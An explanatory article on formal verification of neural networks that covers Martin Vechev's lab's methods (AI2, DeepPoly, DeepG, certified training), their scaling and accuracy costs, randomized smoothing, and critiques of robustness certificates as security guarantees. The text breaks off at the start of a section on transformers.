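# Martin Vechev on what formal verification can and cannot guarantee for deep learning

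## What does it mean to certify a neural network?

To certify a neural network is to prove mathematically that the trained network satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set. Researchers also call this "verification". Testing, by contrast, counts the network's errors on a sample of inputs. Certification research took shape in the late 2010s, after experiments showed that slight changes to an image can make even accurate classifiers go wrong. Many of its tools come from program analysis, which proves facts about software without running it.

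Martin Vechev came to the subject from programming languages and program analysis. He took his doctorate at Cambridge in 2008, worked at IBM Research and joined ETH Zurich in 2012, where he is a professor of computer science and leads the Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems Lab (SRI Lab). He also founded INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia, and is its scientific director. ETH Zurich's *Safe Artificial Intelligence* page lists more than a dozen papers from 2018 to 2021 that Vechev co-wrote, most of them on certification. Two of these, AI2 and DeepPoly, set out the lab's basic methods. Their first authors are his doctoral students Timon Gehr and Gagandeep Singh, respectively.

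### Adversarial examples and the limits of testing

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, often imperceptibly, so that the network gives a wrong answer. Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018), in *AI2*, give examples for networks that read handwritten digits. One attack adds a particular pattern of noise to the image, which makes an undefended network read a 0 as a 9. Another turns the brighter pixels fully white. The change can also be physical. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, mentions that a little vandalism on a stop sign can cause a self-driving car to miss it.

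Testing can find such inputs, but it cannot show that there are none. In one image of an 8 that Gehr and colleagues examined, 84 pixels were bright enough for the brightening attack to apply. If an attacker can brighten each of them independently, and the computer stores brightness as a 64-bit number, there are more than 10^1154 possible images. No one can run the network on all of them. The usual mathematical treatment lets a pixel take any real value in a range, which makes the set infinite.

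A failed search for adversarial examples is therefore weak evidence of robustness. In the slides for *Safe and Robust Deep Learning*, a workshop talk in Waterloo dated 2019 in his list of *Talks and presentations*, Singh contrasts experimental robustness, where researchers try to find a violating input, with certified robustness, where they prove that none exists. For a network trained with a defence, AI2 proved that the noise attack cannot succeed on the image of the 0 at any strength between 0 and 0.3.

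A proof needs a specification, which is a precise statement of what to prove. It consists of a set of inputs R and a condition ψ on the outputs. For a network f, the task is to show that f(x) satisfies ψ for every x in R. The most common specification is local robustness, which requires the network's answer to stay the same for all inputs within a fixed distance of one particular input. For an image, R might contain every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than some small number ε. The condition ψ then requires the original label to keep the highest score.

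Researchers settled on local robustness, a modest requirement, because it does not depend on a definition of correctness. Albarghouthi points out that nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat correctly, so there is no full-correctness property to prove. Robustness only compares the network's answers with one another. Some networks permit broader requirements, such as that an aircraft collision-avoidance system turn right whenever an intruder approaches from the left. Such global properties give stronger guarantees, but Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) observe in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* that they are hard to formulate for images and text, where an individual input feature, such as a pixel, has no clear meaning of its own.

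### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it can prove every true property. Soundness makes a certificate worth having. Completeness is desirable, but many verifiers lack it because it requires so much computation.

Complete verification takes so much computation largely because of the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a simple function that many networks apply after each layer of weighted sums. ReLU computes max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. A complete solver has to consider both cases at each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative, and Singh notes that the number of combinations grows exponentially. A network with 100 such ReLUs has up to 2^100 combinations, about 10^30. Good solvers rule out many of them early, but the problem is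 NP-complete for ordinary ReLU networks, so we should expect any complete method to be too slow on some instances.

An incomplete verifier runs faster than a complete one but sometimes returns no verdict. For example, the lab's own verifier, ETH Zurich's *ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks* (ERAN), prints "Verified safe" when it has a proof and "Verified unsafe" when it has found a concrete adversarial example. Otherwise it prints "Failed", which means the network may or may not be robust around that image.

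### Abstract interpretation and AI2

Vechev's group brought abstract interpretation to neural networks. Patrick and Radhia Cousot had developed the technique for ordinary programs in 1977. The analyst tracks a simple shape that encloses all the possible values in a computation, rather than tracking each value. Each step of the computation has a matching rule, called an abstract transformer, which takes a shape enclosing the step's inputs and returns a shape enclosing its outputs. The rule f# for a step f is sound if f(S) lies inside f#(S) for every shape S. A chain of sound rules is also sound, so if the last shape lies within the outputs that the specification permits, every real output does too.

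The shape usually also contains points that no real input produces, which can prevent the proof of a true property. Gehr and colleagues give an example with four input points, (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), and a step that sends (x1, x2) to (2·x1 − x2, x2). The first output coordinate is never below −1 at these points, so the property "at least −2" holds. But the smallest box around the points has a corner at (0, 3), where the first output coordinate is −3, so the proof fails with boxes. A zonotope, a centrally symmetric shape with flat sides that can lie at an angle, fits the points more closely. It gives a range of −2 to 2, which is just tight enough to prove the property. General polyhedra fit better still but require far more computation.

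AI2 applied this scheme to whole networks. It represents the common layer types, including the convolutional layers of image classifiers, as combinations of linear maps and case distinctions. At a ReLU, AI2 cuts the shape in two where the neuron's value changes sign, processes the parts separately and encloses the results in one new shape. For the brightened 8, a single zonotope captured all the altered images exactly, and AI2 proved in one pass through a convolutional network that the network classifies all of them as 8. According to the paper, no earlier sound analyser could handle convolutional networks.

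### Where boxes fail

Boxes are the shape that takes the least computation, since each neuron needs only a lowest and a highest possible value. Singh's slides show their weakness with a toy network that has two inputs, x1 and x2, each anywhere in [−1, 1], and two outputs, x11 and x12. The claim is that x11 exceeds x12 for every pair of inputs, which would mean the network always picks the same label.

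The box method works forward one neuron at a time:

- The first layer computes x3 = x1 + x2 and x4 = x1 − x2, which both lie in [−2, 2]. ReLU turns them into x5 and x6, both in [0, 2].
- The second layer computes x7 = x5 + x6, in [0, 4], and x8 = x5 − x6, in [−2, 2]. ReLU turns these into x9, in [0, 4], and x10, in [0, 2].
- The outputs are x11 = x9 + x10 + 1, in [1, 7], and x12 = x10, in [0, 2].

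The bounds allow x11 to be as low as 1 and x12 to be as high as 2, so they only guarantee that x11 − x12 is at least −1. A proof needs a lower bound above zero, so the attempt fails even though the claim is true.

The bound of −1 is too loose because both outputs contain x10. It assumes that x10 equals 0 in the formula for x11 and 2 in the formula for x12, which cannot happen on any one input. This is the dependency problem of interval arithmetic, which *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) notes can cause large overestimates when functions are complex.

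### DeepPoly

DeepPoly tracks how neurons depend on one another. In *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) give each neuron a lower and an upper bound written as linear expressions in earlier neurons, plus a lowest and a highest numerical value. For a weighted sum, the two expressions are identical, so they describe the neuron exactly. In the toy network, for example, both expressions for x3 are x1 + x2.

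ReLU is harder because its graph has a bend at zero. Suppose the input x of a ReLU lies between l and u. There are three cases:

- If u ≤ 0, the output is exactly 0.
- If l ≥ 0, the output is exactly x.
- If l is negative and u positive, DeepPoly encloses the bent graph between two straight lines. The upper line is u·(x − l)/(u − l), which joins the two ends of the graph. The lower line is either 0 or x, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lines.

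The method loses precision only in the last case. Both 0 and x are valid lower bounds there, and keeping both would be more exact, but the method keeps only one because the bounds multiply when neurons are combined. Two lower bounds each for x5 and x6 would already give four for x7, and the number would double with every further neuron that enters the sum with a positive weight. This is a convex relaxation, which replaces the network's exact behaviour with a larger and simpler convex set.

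DeepPoly finds a neuron's numerical range by substituting backwards. It starts with the neuron's linear expression, replaces each earlier neuron with its own bound, and repeats until only the network's inputs remain. For an upper bound, it inserts upper bounds where a coefficient is positive and lower bounds where it is negative. For a lower bound, it does the reverse. Terms that occur more than once can cancel during the substitution.

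In the toy network, x3 and x4 both range over [−2, 2], so the upper lines for their ReLUs are x5 ≤ 0.5·x3 + 1 and x6 ≤ 0.5·x4 + 1, and the lower bound is 0 for both. Adding the upper lines gives x7 ≤ 0.5·x3 + 0.5·x4 + 2. Since x3 + x4 equals 2·x1, this reduces to x7 ≤ x1 + 2, which is at most 3. The box method gave 4, and the true maximum is 2.

The proof treats the difference between the outputs as one more neuron, x13 = x11 − x12. Substituting one layer back gives (x9 + x10 + 1) − x10, which simplifies to x9 + 1. Since x7 is the sum of x5 and x6, neither of which can be negative, x7 is at least 0 and x9 equals x7. Therefore x13 is at least 1, and the first output exceeds the second for all of the infinitely many inputs in the square.

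The network is small enough to work out the actual ranges by hand, which shows how much each method overestimates:

| Quantity | Boxes | DeepPoly | Actual range |
|---|---|---|---|
| x7 | [0, 4] | [0, 3] | [0, 2] |
| x11 | [1, 7] | [1, 5.5] | [1, 5] |
| x12 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x11 − x12 | [−1, 7] | [1, 4] | [1, 3] |

Tighter ranges for the individual outputs would not have been enough. DeepPoly lowers the upper bound on x11 from 7 to 5.5, but subtracting the separate ranges of x11 and x12 would still give a lower bound of −1. The proof succeeds in this example because of the cancellation, after which even the box range for x9 would be enough to finish it. In larger networks the dependencies run through many layers, and DeepPoly follows them back to the inputs. The computation this takes for each neuron grows with the number of layers and the square of the widest layer's size.

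Singh and colleagues proved that each rule is sound and designed DeepPoly to account for rounding in floating-point arithmetic. They criticised two earlier verifiers for ignoring rounding, since a theorem about exact real numbers may not hold for a network that computes with rounded ones. *No Soundness in the Real World* argues that verification with intervals or zonotopes is still, in general, not sound in practice. Two other tools from Vechev's group use zonotopes.

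The same procedure extends to classifiers with more labels. For a digit reader with ten labels, DeepPoly computes a lower bound on the difference between the expected digit's score and each rival's, and all nine bounds must be above zero. It can also handle some changes beyond simple pixel noise. To certify an image against rotation, DeepPoly's developers divide the range of angles into small pieces, enclose the rotated images for each piece, and prove the property piece by piece. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, still describe DeepPoly as one of the most widely used certifiers. When one of its lower bounds is zero or below, the analysis alone does not show whether an adversarial example exists or the straight lines were too loose.

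## What has Vechev said certification can do, and what does a certificate leave open?

Vechev has said little in public about certification, and most of it concerns aims. One exception is his view that DeepPoly is highly efficient and can scale to networks with especially many neurons. The Swiss research magazine Horizons paraphrases this view, without figures, in *Testing artificial intelligence*, an undated article on the 2019 paper. The article adds that his team would next look at larger and more complicated image distortions and was working on networks structured from the start to be easier to test.

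The article also says that DeepPoly assesses the "global stability" of networks. This is wrong, since DeepPoly proves only local robustness, and the mistake is apparently the magazine's own. *When to Trust AI*, a survey by Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), uses "global robustness" for the stability of predictions over the whole input space. No useful classifier could be globally robust in the literal sense, because there are always inputs arbitrarily close together on either side of the boundary between two labels. Researchers who work on global robustness avoid this problem by letting the network abstain near a boundary.

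On 9 March 2021 Vechev spoke at the European Parliament about next-generation AI and how Europe could come to lead in safe, robust and trustworthy systems. LatticeFlow AI, a company he co-founded, gives only this theme in its notice of the event, *Prof. Martin Vechev Talks About Next-Generation AI at the European Parliament* (2021).

His most ambitious statement came with a €2 million European Research Council grant for a project called SafeAI (INSAIT, *Prof. Vechev receives ERC Grant for outstanding research*, 18 March 2022). He told the technology news site The Recursive that the main objective was to invent techniques for building AI systems that people can rely on, "with suitable mathematical guarantees, across any application domain of machine learning". The project had separate packages for new certification methods, training certifiable models, and theoretical questions. He said the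 grant would let his group focus on "this fundamental problem for the next 5 years".

None of these statements deals with what a certificate leaves open, and his later remarks hardly mention certification. BTA's *INSAIT Director Martin Vechev* reports him telling a meeting of Bulgarian media that people will always be needed to watch whether AI makes "obvious or less obvious mistakes", but he was talking about journalism. A podcast from The Recursive is more relevant, although it concerns research in general. According to the site's summary, one lesson he took from his doctorate at Cambridge was that defining a problem matters more than solving it. In certification, defining the problem means writing the specification, and most objections to certificates concern what the specification omits.

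"Any application domain" is best read as a research goal. Certification can in principle apply to any domain where someone can write down a set of inputs R and a condition ψ on the outputs. Papers that Vechev co-wrote before the grant show how much work a new kind of specification takes and what the specification still excludes.

### Rotations and other geometric changes

The usual specification, which lets each pixel vary by up to ε, suits an attacker who adds faint noise but describes most real-world changes badly. In *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, a 2019 paper with Vechev as last author, Balunović, Baader and colleagues track one bright pixel of a handwritten digit as the image rotates. At 0.7 radians, or about 40 degrees, its brightness has fallen from nearly 1 to 0.44. A noise specification would need an ε above 0.5 to include this change, but that would also let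 every image become the same uniform grey, so no network that gives different answers for different images could keep them all.

The paper's system, DeepG, takes the range of angles as the specification instead. It has to enclose every image that a rotation in that range can produce, and it does so one pixel at a time:

- It samples some angles and computes the pixel's brightness at each. In the example, the angle φ runs from 0 to π/4 and five samples give 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. Linear programming then finds the best straight line that stays below all five, which is 1.07 − 0.9φ.
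- Between the samples, the true brightness may dip below this line. DeepG bounds the error by using a limit on how fast brightness can change with the angle. Here the line is at most 0.10 too high.
- It lowers the line by that amount. The result, 0.97 − 0.9φ, is a valid lower bound at every angle in the range.

The same procedure produces an upper line. DeepPoly receives the two lines for each pixel and tries to prove that the label stays the same. Since all the lines depend on the same angle, DeepPoly can account for how the pixels change together. Interval bounds lose this connection, much as the boxes did in the toy network.

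DeepG certified 87.8% of a sample of handwritten digit images against every rotation between −30 and +30 degrees, while the group's earlier interval method certified 7.1%. The sample was 100 randomly drawn test images, minus any that the network misread before rotation. The researchers also tried 100 random rotations of each image and found no errors, so they had neither a proof nor a counterexample for about one image in eight.

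DeepG also handles shifts, scaling, shearing and changes of brightness, alone or combined. The meta-review from NeurIPS (2019), the conference that accepted the paper, called DeepG "apparently the first" to verify non-trivial combinations of such changes. Horizons had announced this step towards more complicated distortions.

Each proof is exact but covers only one image. The 87.8% figure is a sample statistic, like an ordinary test score, so it gives only an estimate of how the network treats other digits. With about 100 images, the margin of error is roughly six percentage points either way. Each proof also covers only the changes described by the formula in its specification. DeepG rotates a flat picture and fills in the pixels by interpolation. This doesn't reproduce the changes in perspective and shadow that a camera records as it approaches a road sign from the side.

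### Individual fairness

A specification can also be about fairness rather than images. In *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (2020), Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues, again with Vechev as last author, certify that a network treats similar people alike. Someone the paper calls the data regulator first has to define "similar" with a logical rule. In one example, two people are similar if they match in every category except race and differ by at most a fixed amount in each numerical attribute, such as income. R is then the set of all possible people who are similar to a given person, and ψ requires that they all receive the same decision.

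The method divides the work between a data producer and a data consumer. The producer trains an encoder, a network that turns each person's record into a short list of numbers and places similar people close together. For a given person, a solver then finds the greatest distance ε between that person's list and the list of anyone similar. The consumer builds the classifier that makes the decisions and proves that it gives the same answer for every list within ε of that person's. This is an ordinary proof of local robustness, so the consumer needs neither the similarity rule nor the original record.

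On health records, with a rule that covered both categories and numbers, the share of people with a certificate rose from 24.7% under standard training to 97.3%, while accuracy stayed at 80.7%. The encoder had only one hidden layer of 20 neurons. Each certificate holds for one person, so both parties have to run the computation again for each new person.

These two percentages also show that a certified prediction can be wrong. The classifier was wrong about 19.3% of people, but only 2.7% lacked a certificate, so at least 16.6% had a certificate for a wrong prediction. For them, the proof shows that anyone similar would have received the same wrong prediction.

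The paper, which Vechev wrote with three co-authors, is the closest thing to a statement by him on this kind of limit. They write that individual fairness is "far from sufficient to provide any ethical guarantees", since a system that treats everyone equally badly would satisfy it. A well-meaning regulator may build a bias into the similarity rule without noticing. A data producer who ignores the rule, or deliberately learns a discriminatory representation, defeats the method altogether.

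For photographs of people, even the rule is hard to write, because no pixel stands for age or skin colour. In *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*, another paper from Vechev's group, Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues (2021) use a generative model, a network that can produce images, to describe which people count as similar. They report increases of up to 90% in certified individual fairness with little loss of accuracy. I infer, though, that the specification depends on a second trained network. If that network represents some group of people poorly, the set of "similar" people will be wrong and the proof will not show the error.

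### The case against certificates as security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. Their main objection concerns the certified distance, which is a distance within which the network's label does not change. Researchers usually present it as the distance within which no adversarial example exists, but the two are the same only if the network's original answer was right.

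In an experiment, researchers have the true labels and can check the network's answers against them, as DeepG's developers did when they dropped the misread images. Once a network is in use, nobody has those labels. If a vandal has already altered a stop sign so that the network reads it as a speed limit, a verifier may well prove that this wrong answer is stable. It has then measured how far the image is from being read correctly again. Cullen and colleagues state as a theorem that the existence of a certificate gives no information about whether someone has tampered with the input. A classifier that gave everything the same label would get a certificate for every input.

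A second theorem concerns how one measures the size of a change. Some certificates limit the largest change to any single pixel. Others limit the ℓ2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Take an ℓ2 certificate of radius 1 for a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1. An attacker who changes all 784 pixels by 1/28, or about 0.036, reaches the edge of the certified region, and slightly larger changes fall outside it. Conversely, a certificate that lets every pixel vary by 0.1 does not cover an image in which one pixel changes by 0.2. An attacker can choose a change that the defender's measure does not cover, and rotations usually fall outside both kinds of certificate. Theft of the model and backdoors planted during training are separate threats.

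Certificates may help an attacker, because anyone who can see the certified distance knows where not to search for adversarial examples. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend that only trusted people have access to that distance. They also worry that a company that believes its model has a guarantee may see no need for other protection, in which case the certificate provides "more security theater than actual security".

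The two theorems are hard to dispute because they follow almost directly from the definitions. The claim about security theatre is a prediction about how people will behave. The paper supports it by analogy with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee for personal data that can end up as advertising. It doesn't cite cases of companies that dropped their defences because of a certificate.

### Replies to the critique

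Cullen and colleagues consider two replies. The first is that partial protection is still protection. They accept this, and agree that the label will hold if an attacker stays within the certified set, but they argue that the word "guarantee" will lead users to expect more. The second is that researchers write for technical readers and are not responsible for what others expect. They answer that technical readers also need to know the limits, and that without clear explanations, people who do not follow the details will overrate the result.

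I find the first reply stronger than they allow, because the misunderstanding they fear comes from how people describe certificates and can be corrected by describing them more carefully. Kwiatkowska and Zhang, for example, present certification as a check on individual, possibly critical decisions. Because it takes so much computation, they recommend it for safety-critical or security-critical uses, within a wider process that includes regulation and clear accountability.

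The objection about tampered inputs is also much weaker when there is no attacker and engineers run the checks before deployment, on images whose labels they know. For example, in *Certified geometric robustness* (2026), Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA aim to prove that small rotations, shifts and changes of scale do not alter the output of networks that detect runways during landing. Their tool, Super-DeepG, builds on DeepG but replaces the linear programming and repeated search with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate in parallel, which makes it up to 526 times faster. They rejected methods with only probabilistic guarantees as insufficient for their purpose.

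The narrow specification is less of a drawback here, because a landing aircraft does tilt and drift, and the engineers can say by how much. But Super-DeepG still analyses each image separately and assumes that the network classifies the original correctly. No proof about the network can establish whether the test images represent the runways and weather that pilots will meet.

The proof also does not cover the hardware and software that run the network. *No Soundness in the Real World* used specially built networks to show that DeepPoly and other verifiers can miss harmful behaviour that appears only on particular hardware or software. The verifier itself may also contain errors. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a certifier whose code comes with a machine-checked proof. While building it, the developers found soundness faults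 in both the design and the implementation of earlier certifiers for global robustness.

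## How large a network can be certified, and at what cost?

Vechev gave no figures for how far DeepPoly can scale, but his group's papers and software contain some. In 2019 the group certified images on a network with 967,000 neurons, and the field's annual contest now includes a network with 138 million parameters. The difficulty of certification depends at least as much on how developers trained the network, how many of its inputs may vary, and by how much, as on the network's size.

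### Why exact verification takes exponential time

Most current complete verifiers use branch and bound to handle undecided ReLUs, whose input could be positive or negative. The verifier first tries a fast relaxation such as DeepPoly. If that fails to prove the property, the verifier picks an undecided ReLU and splits the problem into two cases, one where the ReLU's input is negative and one where it is positive. In each case that ReLU is a straight line, so the bounds get tighter. The verifier then tries to prove the property in both cases and splits again wherever it fails.

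The function y = ReLU(x) − x/2, with x between −1 and 1, has a true minimum of 0. DeepPoly's lower line for the ReLU is either 0 or x, and both give a lower bound of −0.5, so DeepPoly cannot prove that y stays above −0.1. One split is enough to prove it, because y equals −x/2 on the negative side and x/2 on the positive side, so it is never below 0. In a sum of 20 copies of the formula, each with its own input, every undecided ReLU lowers the bound by 0.5, so the verifier has to split all 20, which makes 2^20 cases, or about a million.

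A better relaxation can sometimes avoid this. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts the slope of the lower line instead of choosing between 0 and 1. With a slope of 1/2, the bound on y is exactly 0, and the sum of 20 copies needs no splits. But no such method is likely to work for every network.

Such improvements have made exact verification routine for some small networks. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 neurons. According to Singh's slides, Reluplex, a complete solver from 2017, took more than 32 hours on an ACAS test that ERAN finished in 227 seconds. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem.

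### Why relaxations lose precision with depth

Relaxations avoid the explosion of cases, but their errors accumulate from layer to layer. For example, the first layer of the toy network computes x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. If both inputs lie in [−1, 1], both outputs lie in [−2, 2]. Applying the same layer again gives 2·x1 and 2·x2, which still lie in [−2, 2], but the box method returns [−4, 4]. Each further pair of layers doubles the overestimate, so after 20 layers the box is about a thousand times too wide.

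DeepPoly would lose no precision in this example because it treats weighted sums exactly. Its errors start at undecided ReLUs and then compound. If a range is too wide, later ReLUs can appear undecided when they are not, and the gap between their upper and lower lines grows.

The group's later analysis PRIMA, which bounds several neurons jointly, is more precise but still certifies a smaller share of images when the network is deeper. ETH Zurich's page for ERAN gives results on 1,000 handwritten digits for networks with ordinary training. For a network described as six layers of 100 neurons, at most 842 images could be robust, and PRIMA certified 510 of them, or 61%. For a network with nine layers, still fewer than 1,000 neurons, it certified 428 of a possible 820, or 52%, and the average time per image rose from 159 to 301 seconds.

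### The 2019 results on large networks

The group certified much larger networks with GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors, and with training methods that make proofs easier. Singh's slides give results for 500 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Some of the networks were trained with the group's DiffAI method to make them easier to verify. Others had only adversarial training, in which developers attack the network during training so that it learns to resist.

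| Network | Training | ε | Correct | Certified | Certified share of correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 (967,000 neurons) | DiffAI | 0.03 | 174 (34.8%) | 114 (22.8%) | 65.5% |
| ResNet-18 (558,000 neurons) | DiffAI | 0.03 | 193 (38.6%) | 139 (27.8%) | 72.0% |
| ResNet-18 (558,000 neurons) | Adversarial | 0.002 | 419 (83.8%) | 324 (64.8%) | 77.3% |

The adversarially trained network looks far better, but its certificates cover changes of only 0.002 to each colour value, compared with 0.03 for the other network. CIFAR-10 stores each colour value at one of 256 levels, about 0.004 apart. A change of 0.002 cannot reach the next level, so each certificate at that size covers only one image that the format can store. At 0.03, every colour value can move by up to seven levels.

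The two ResNet-18 networks show the trade-off between accuracy and provability most directly. Training with DiffAI made proofs possible at a meaningful distance, but the network classified only 38.6% of the images correctly, compared with 83.8% for the adversarially trained network. The slides give no result for the adversarially trained network at 0.03.

Training also affected which analysis was precise enough to certify images. On the adversarially trained ResNet-18, a method based on boxes certified none of the images, while GPUPoly certified 324. On the DiffAI version, the box method certified 129 and GPUPoly 139. GPUPoly was also faster on the DiffAI network, with the slides listing 37 seconds, compared with 1,400 on the adversarially trained one.

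GPUPoly later became much faster. The 2021 paper *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, with Vechev as last author, reports a robustness proof for a 34-layer network with a million neurons in about 34.5 milliseconds. By then, low accuracy limited these specially trained networks more than computing time did.

### Certified training from DiffAI to SABR

DiffAI, which Mirman, Gehr and Vechev introduced in 2018, uses the verifier's bounds during training. For each training image, it builds a box containing every permitted altered version of the image and passes that box through the network. The output box gives an upper limit on the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, for any image in the input box. DiffAI then adjusts the weights to lower that limit. Interval bound propagation (IBP), published by another group the same year, works in much the same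 way.

The drawback is that the network has to keep its boxes small as well as classify images correctly. It keeps them small partly by switching neurons off, which reduces accuracy. Training with tighter relaxations often gives worse results. The group's *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2022) attributes this to the loss, which can jump or change sharply when the weights change slightly. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) still describes the box, the least precise relaxation, as the most effective one for training.

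SABR, from the 2023 paper *Certified Training: Small Boxes are All You Need*, keeps boxes but makes them smaller. It attacks the network to find an image within distance ε that nearly maximizes the loss. It then sends only a small box around that image through the network, with radius λε, where λ is a fraction chosen in advance. The resulting loss is no longer a true upper limit, because the small box leaves out part of the region. The certificates are still sound because a separate verifier checks the full region after training.

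On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, published certified accuracy rose from 52.85% for IBP to 62.84% for SABR, and ordinary accuracy rose from 66.84% to 79.24%. Such comparisons can be misleading, because researchers often copied older results that used other verifiers and poorly chosen training settings. CTBench therefore retrained the main methods on one architecture, tuned each one, and used a single verifier.

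Much of the apparent progress at larger distances disappeared. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, tuned IBP reached a certified accuracy of 35.28%, and the best method, MTL-IBP, reached 35.41%. MTL-IBP had a larger advantage in ordinary accuracy, with 54.28% against 48.51% for IBP. At ε = 2/255, certified accuracy was clearly higher for MTL-IBP (64.41%) and SABR (63.61%) than for IBP (55.99%). MTL-IBP, which researchers outside Vechev's group developed, trains on a weighted mixture of the loss under attack and the IBP loss.

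Ladner and colleagues list slightly higher figures for new MTL-IBP networks in the 2026 contest. The table shows the highest certified accuracy from each source, with the same network's ordinary accuracy in brackets.

| Images and ε | Accuracy, standard training | CTBench | VNN-COMP 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0.1 | 99.50% | 98.52% (99.16%) | – |
| Handwritten digits, 0.3 | 99.50% | 93.95% (98.56%) | – |
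| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27% | 64.41% (78.82%) | 66.04% (83.54%) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27% | 35.41% (54.28%) | 35.49% (57.19%) |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes), 1/255 | 47.96% | 27.73% (35.97%) | 28.35% (41.89%) |

Handwritten digits are close to solved at 0.1. For colour photographs, networks that can be certified still lose a lot of accuracy. CTBench's adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 got 88.67% of the images right and withstood attacks on 72.41%. But the verifier, allowed 1,000 seconds per image, certified none of the first ten. Mao and colleagues' results on the digits at 0.1 partly explain this. IBP left only about a third as many ReLUs undecided as a strong adversarial training method did, so a solver has fewer cases to split.

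Some images seem hard to certify whatever the training method. Of 10,000 digits, 452 were not certified at 0.3 for any of six networks, each trained with a different method. If the networks had failed independently, the expected number would have been close to zero.

Proofs can still take a lot of computing time even with certified training. For the six networks behind the 2026 figures, α,β-CROWN ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 problems and left 2,994 undecided. Those undecided problems alone took almost 35 days of computing. On a wider CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, it certified 60.28% of the images and left 14.33% undecided. True robust accuracy could therefore be between about 60% and 75%, so this network may be more robust than the narrower one in the table.

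### What the theorems prove

Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable with convex relaxations? Papers from Vechev's group give a mixed answer.

*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2020) proves that for any continuous function on a bounded, closed region and any error δ above zero, there is a ReLU network that box analysis can bound accurately. On every box in the region, the analysis gives a minimum and a maximum within δ of the function's true values. So if an accurate and robust classifier exists, some ReLU network can approximate it closely and have its robustness proved by box analysis. The theorem does not show that training will find this network, and Albarghouthi adds that the construction is likely to be exponentially large.

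*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021), by Mirman, Baader and Vechev, proves that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid robustness specification over those points that box analysis cannot prove. This is consistent with the earlier theorem, which fixes the permitted error and then builds a network to suit it, because here the specification is chosen after the network. The paper also proves a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer. For any radius α below 1, there is a set of on the order of 1/α points, two units apart, that no such network can classify with box-provable robustness at that radius.

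More precise relaxations help, but they also have limits. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2024), Baader, Müller, Mao and Vechev study which functions a ReLU network can represent in a form that a relaxation analyses without error. For functions of one input, tighter relaxations allow more functions to be represented this way. For several inputs, some convex, increasing, piecewise-linear functions have no such representation, even under the tightest relaxation that treats each ReLU separately.

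The maximum of two numbers is a simple function of this type. The usual network computes it as y + ReLU(x − y). If x and y lie between 0 and 1, the upper line for the ReLU is 0.5·(x − y) + 0.5. The upper bound on the maximum is then 0.5·x + 0.5·y + 0.5, which can reach 1.5, although the true maximum never exceeds 1.

The theorem rules out exact analysis, but a certificate only needs bounds tight enough to separate the correct label from the others. These results don't prove that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 must stay near its present level.

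### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing scales to larger networks because it needs only the network's outputs. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter set out the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Their classifier adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and returns the class the network predicts most often.

Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the top label has probability at least p > 1/2. The new classifier then keeps that label for every change to the image within an ℓ2 radius of less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.84, the radius is about 0.5. The guarantee holds because a small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, which limits how much the vote can change.

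The guarantee is probabilistic because no one can compute p exactly. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter estimated a lower limit for p from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a 0.1% chance that the limit was wrong. They certified 49% of a sample from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at a radius of 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over an image's 150,528 colour values, alters each value by only 0.0013.

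The certificate also applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, so anyone relying on it has to run the network many times for each prediction. Vechev's group accepted this kind of guarantee in its fairness work on photographs, unlike the engineers who certified runway detectors.

### Transformers and the verification contest

Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, are harder to certify than ReLU image classifiers. Their attention layers multiply uncertain quantities by one another and apply softmax, a smooth function that turns scores into proportions. A verifier needs a relaxation for each of these operations, and the errors from these relaxations compound.

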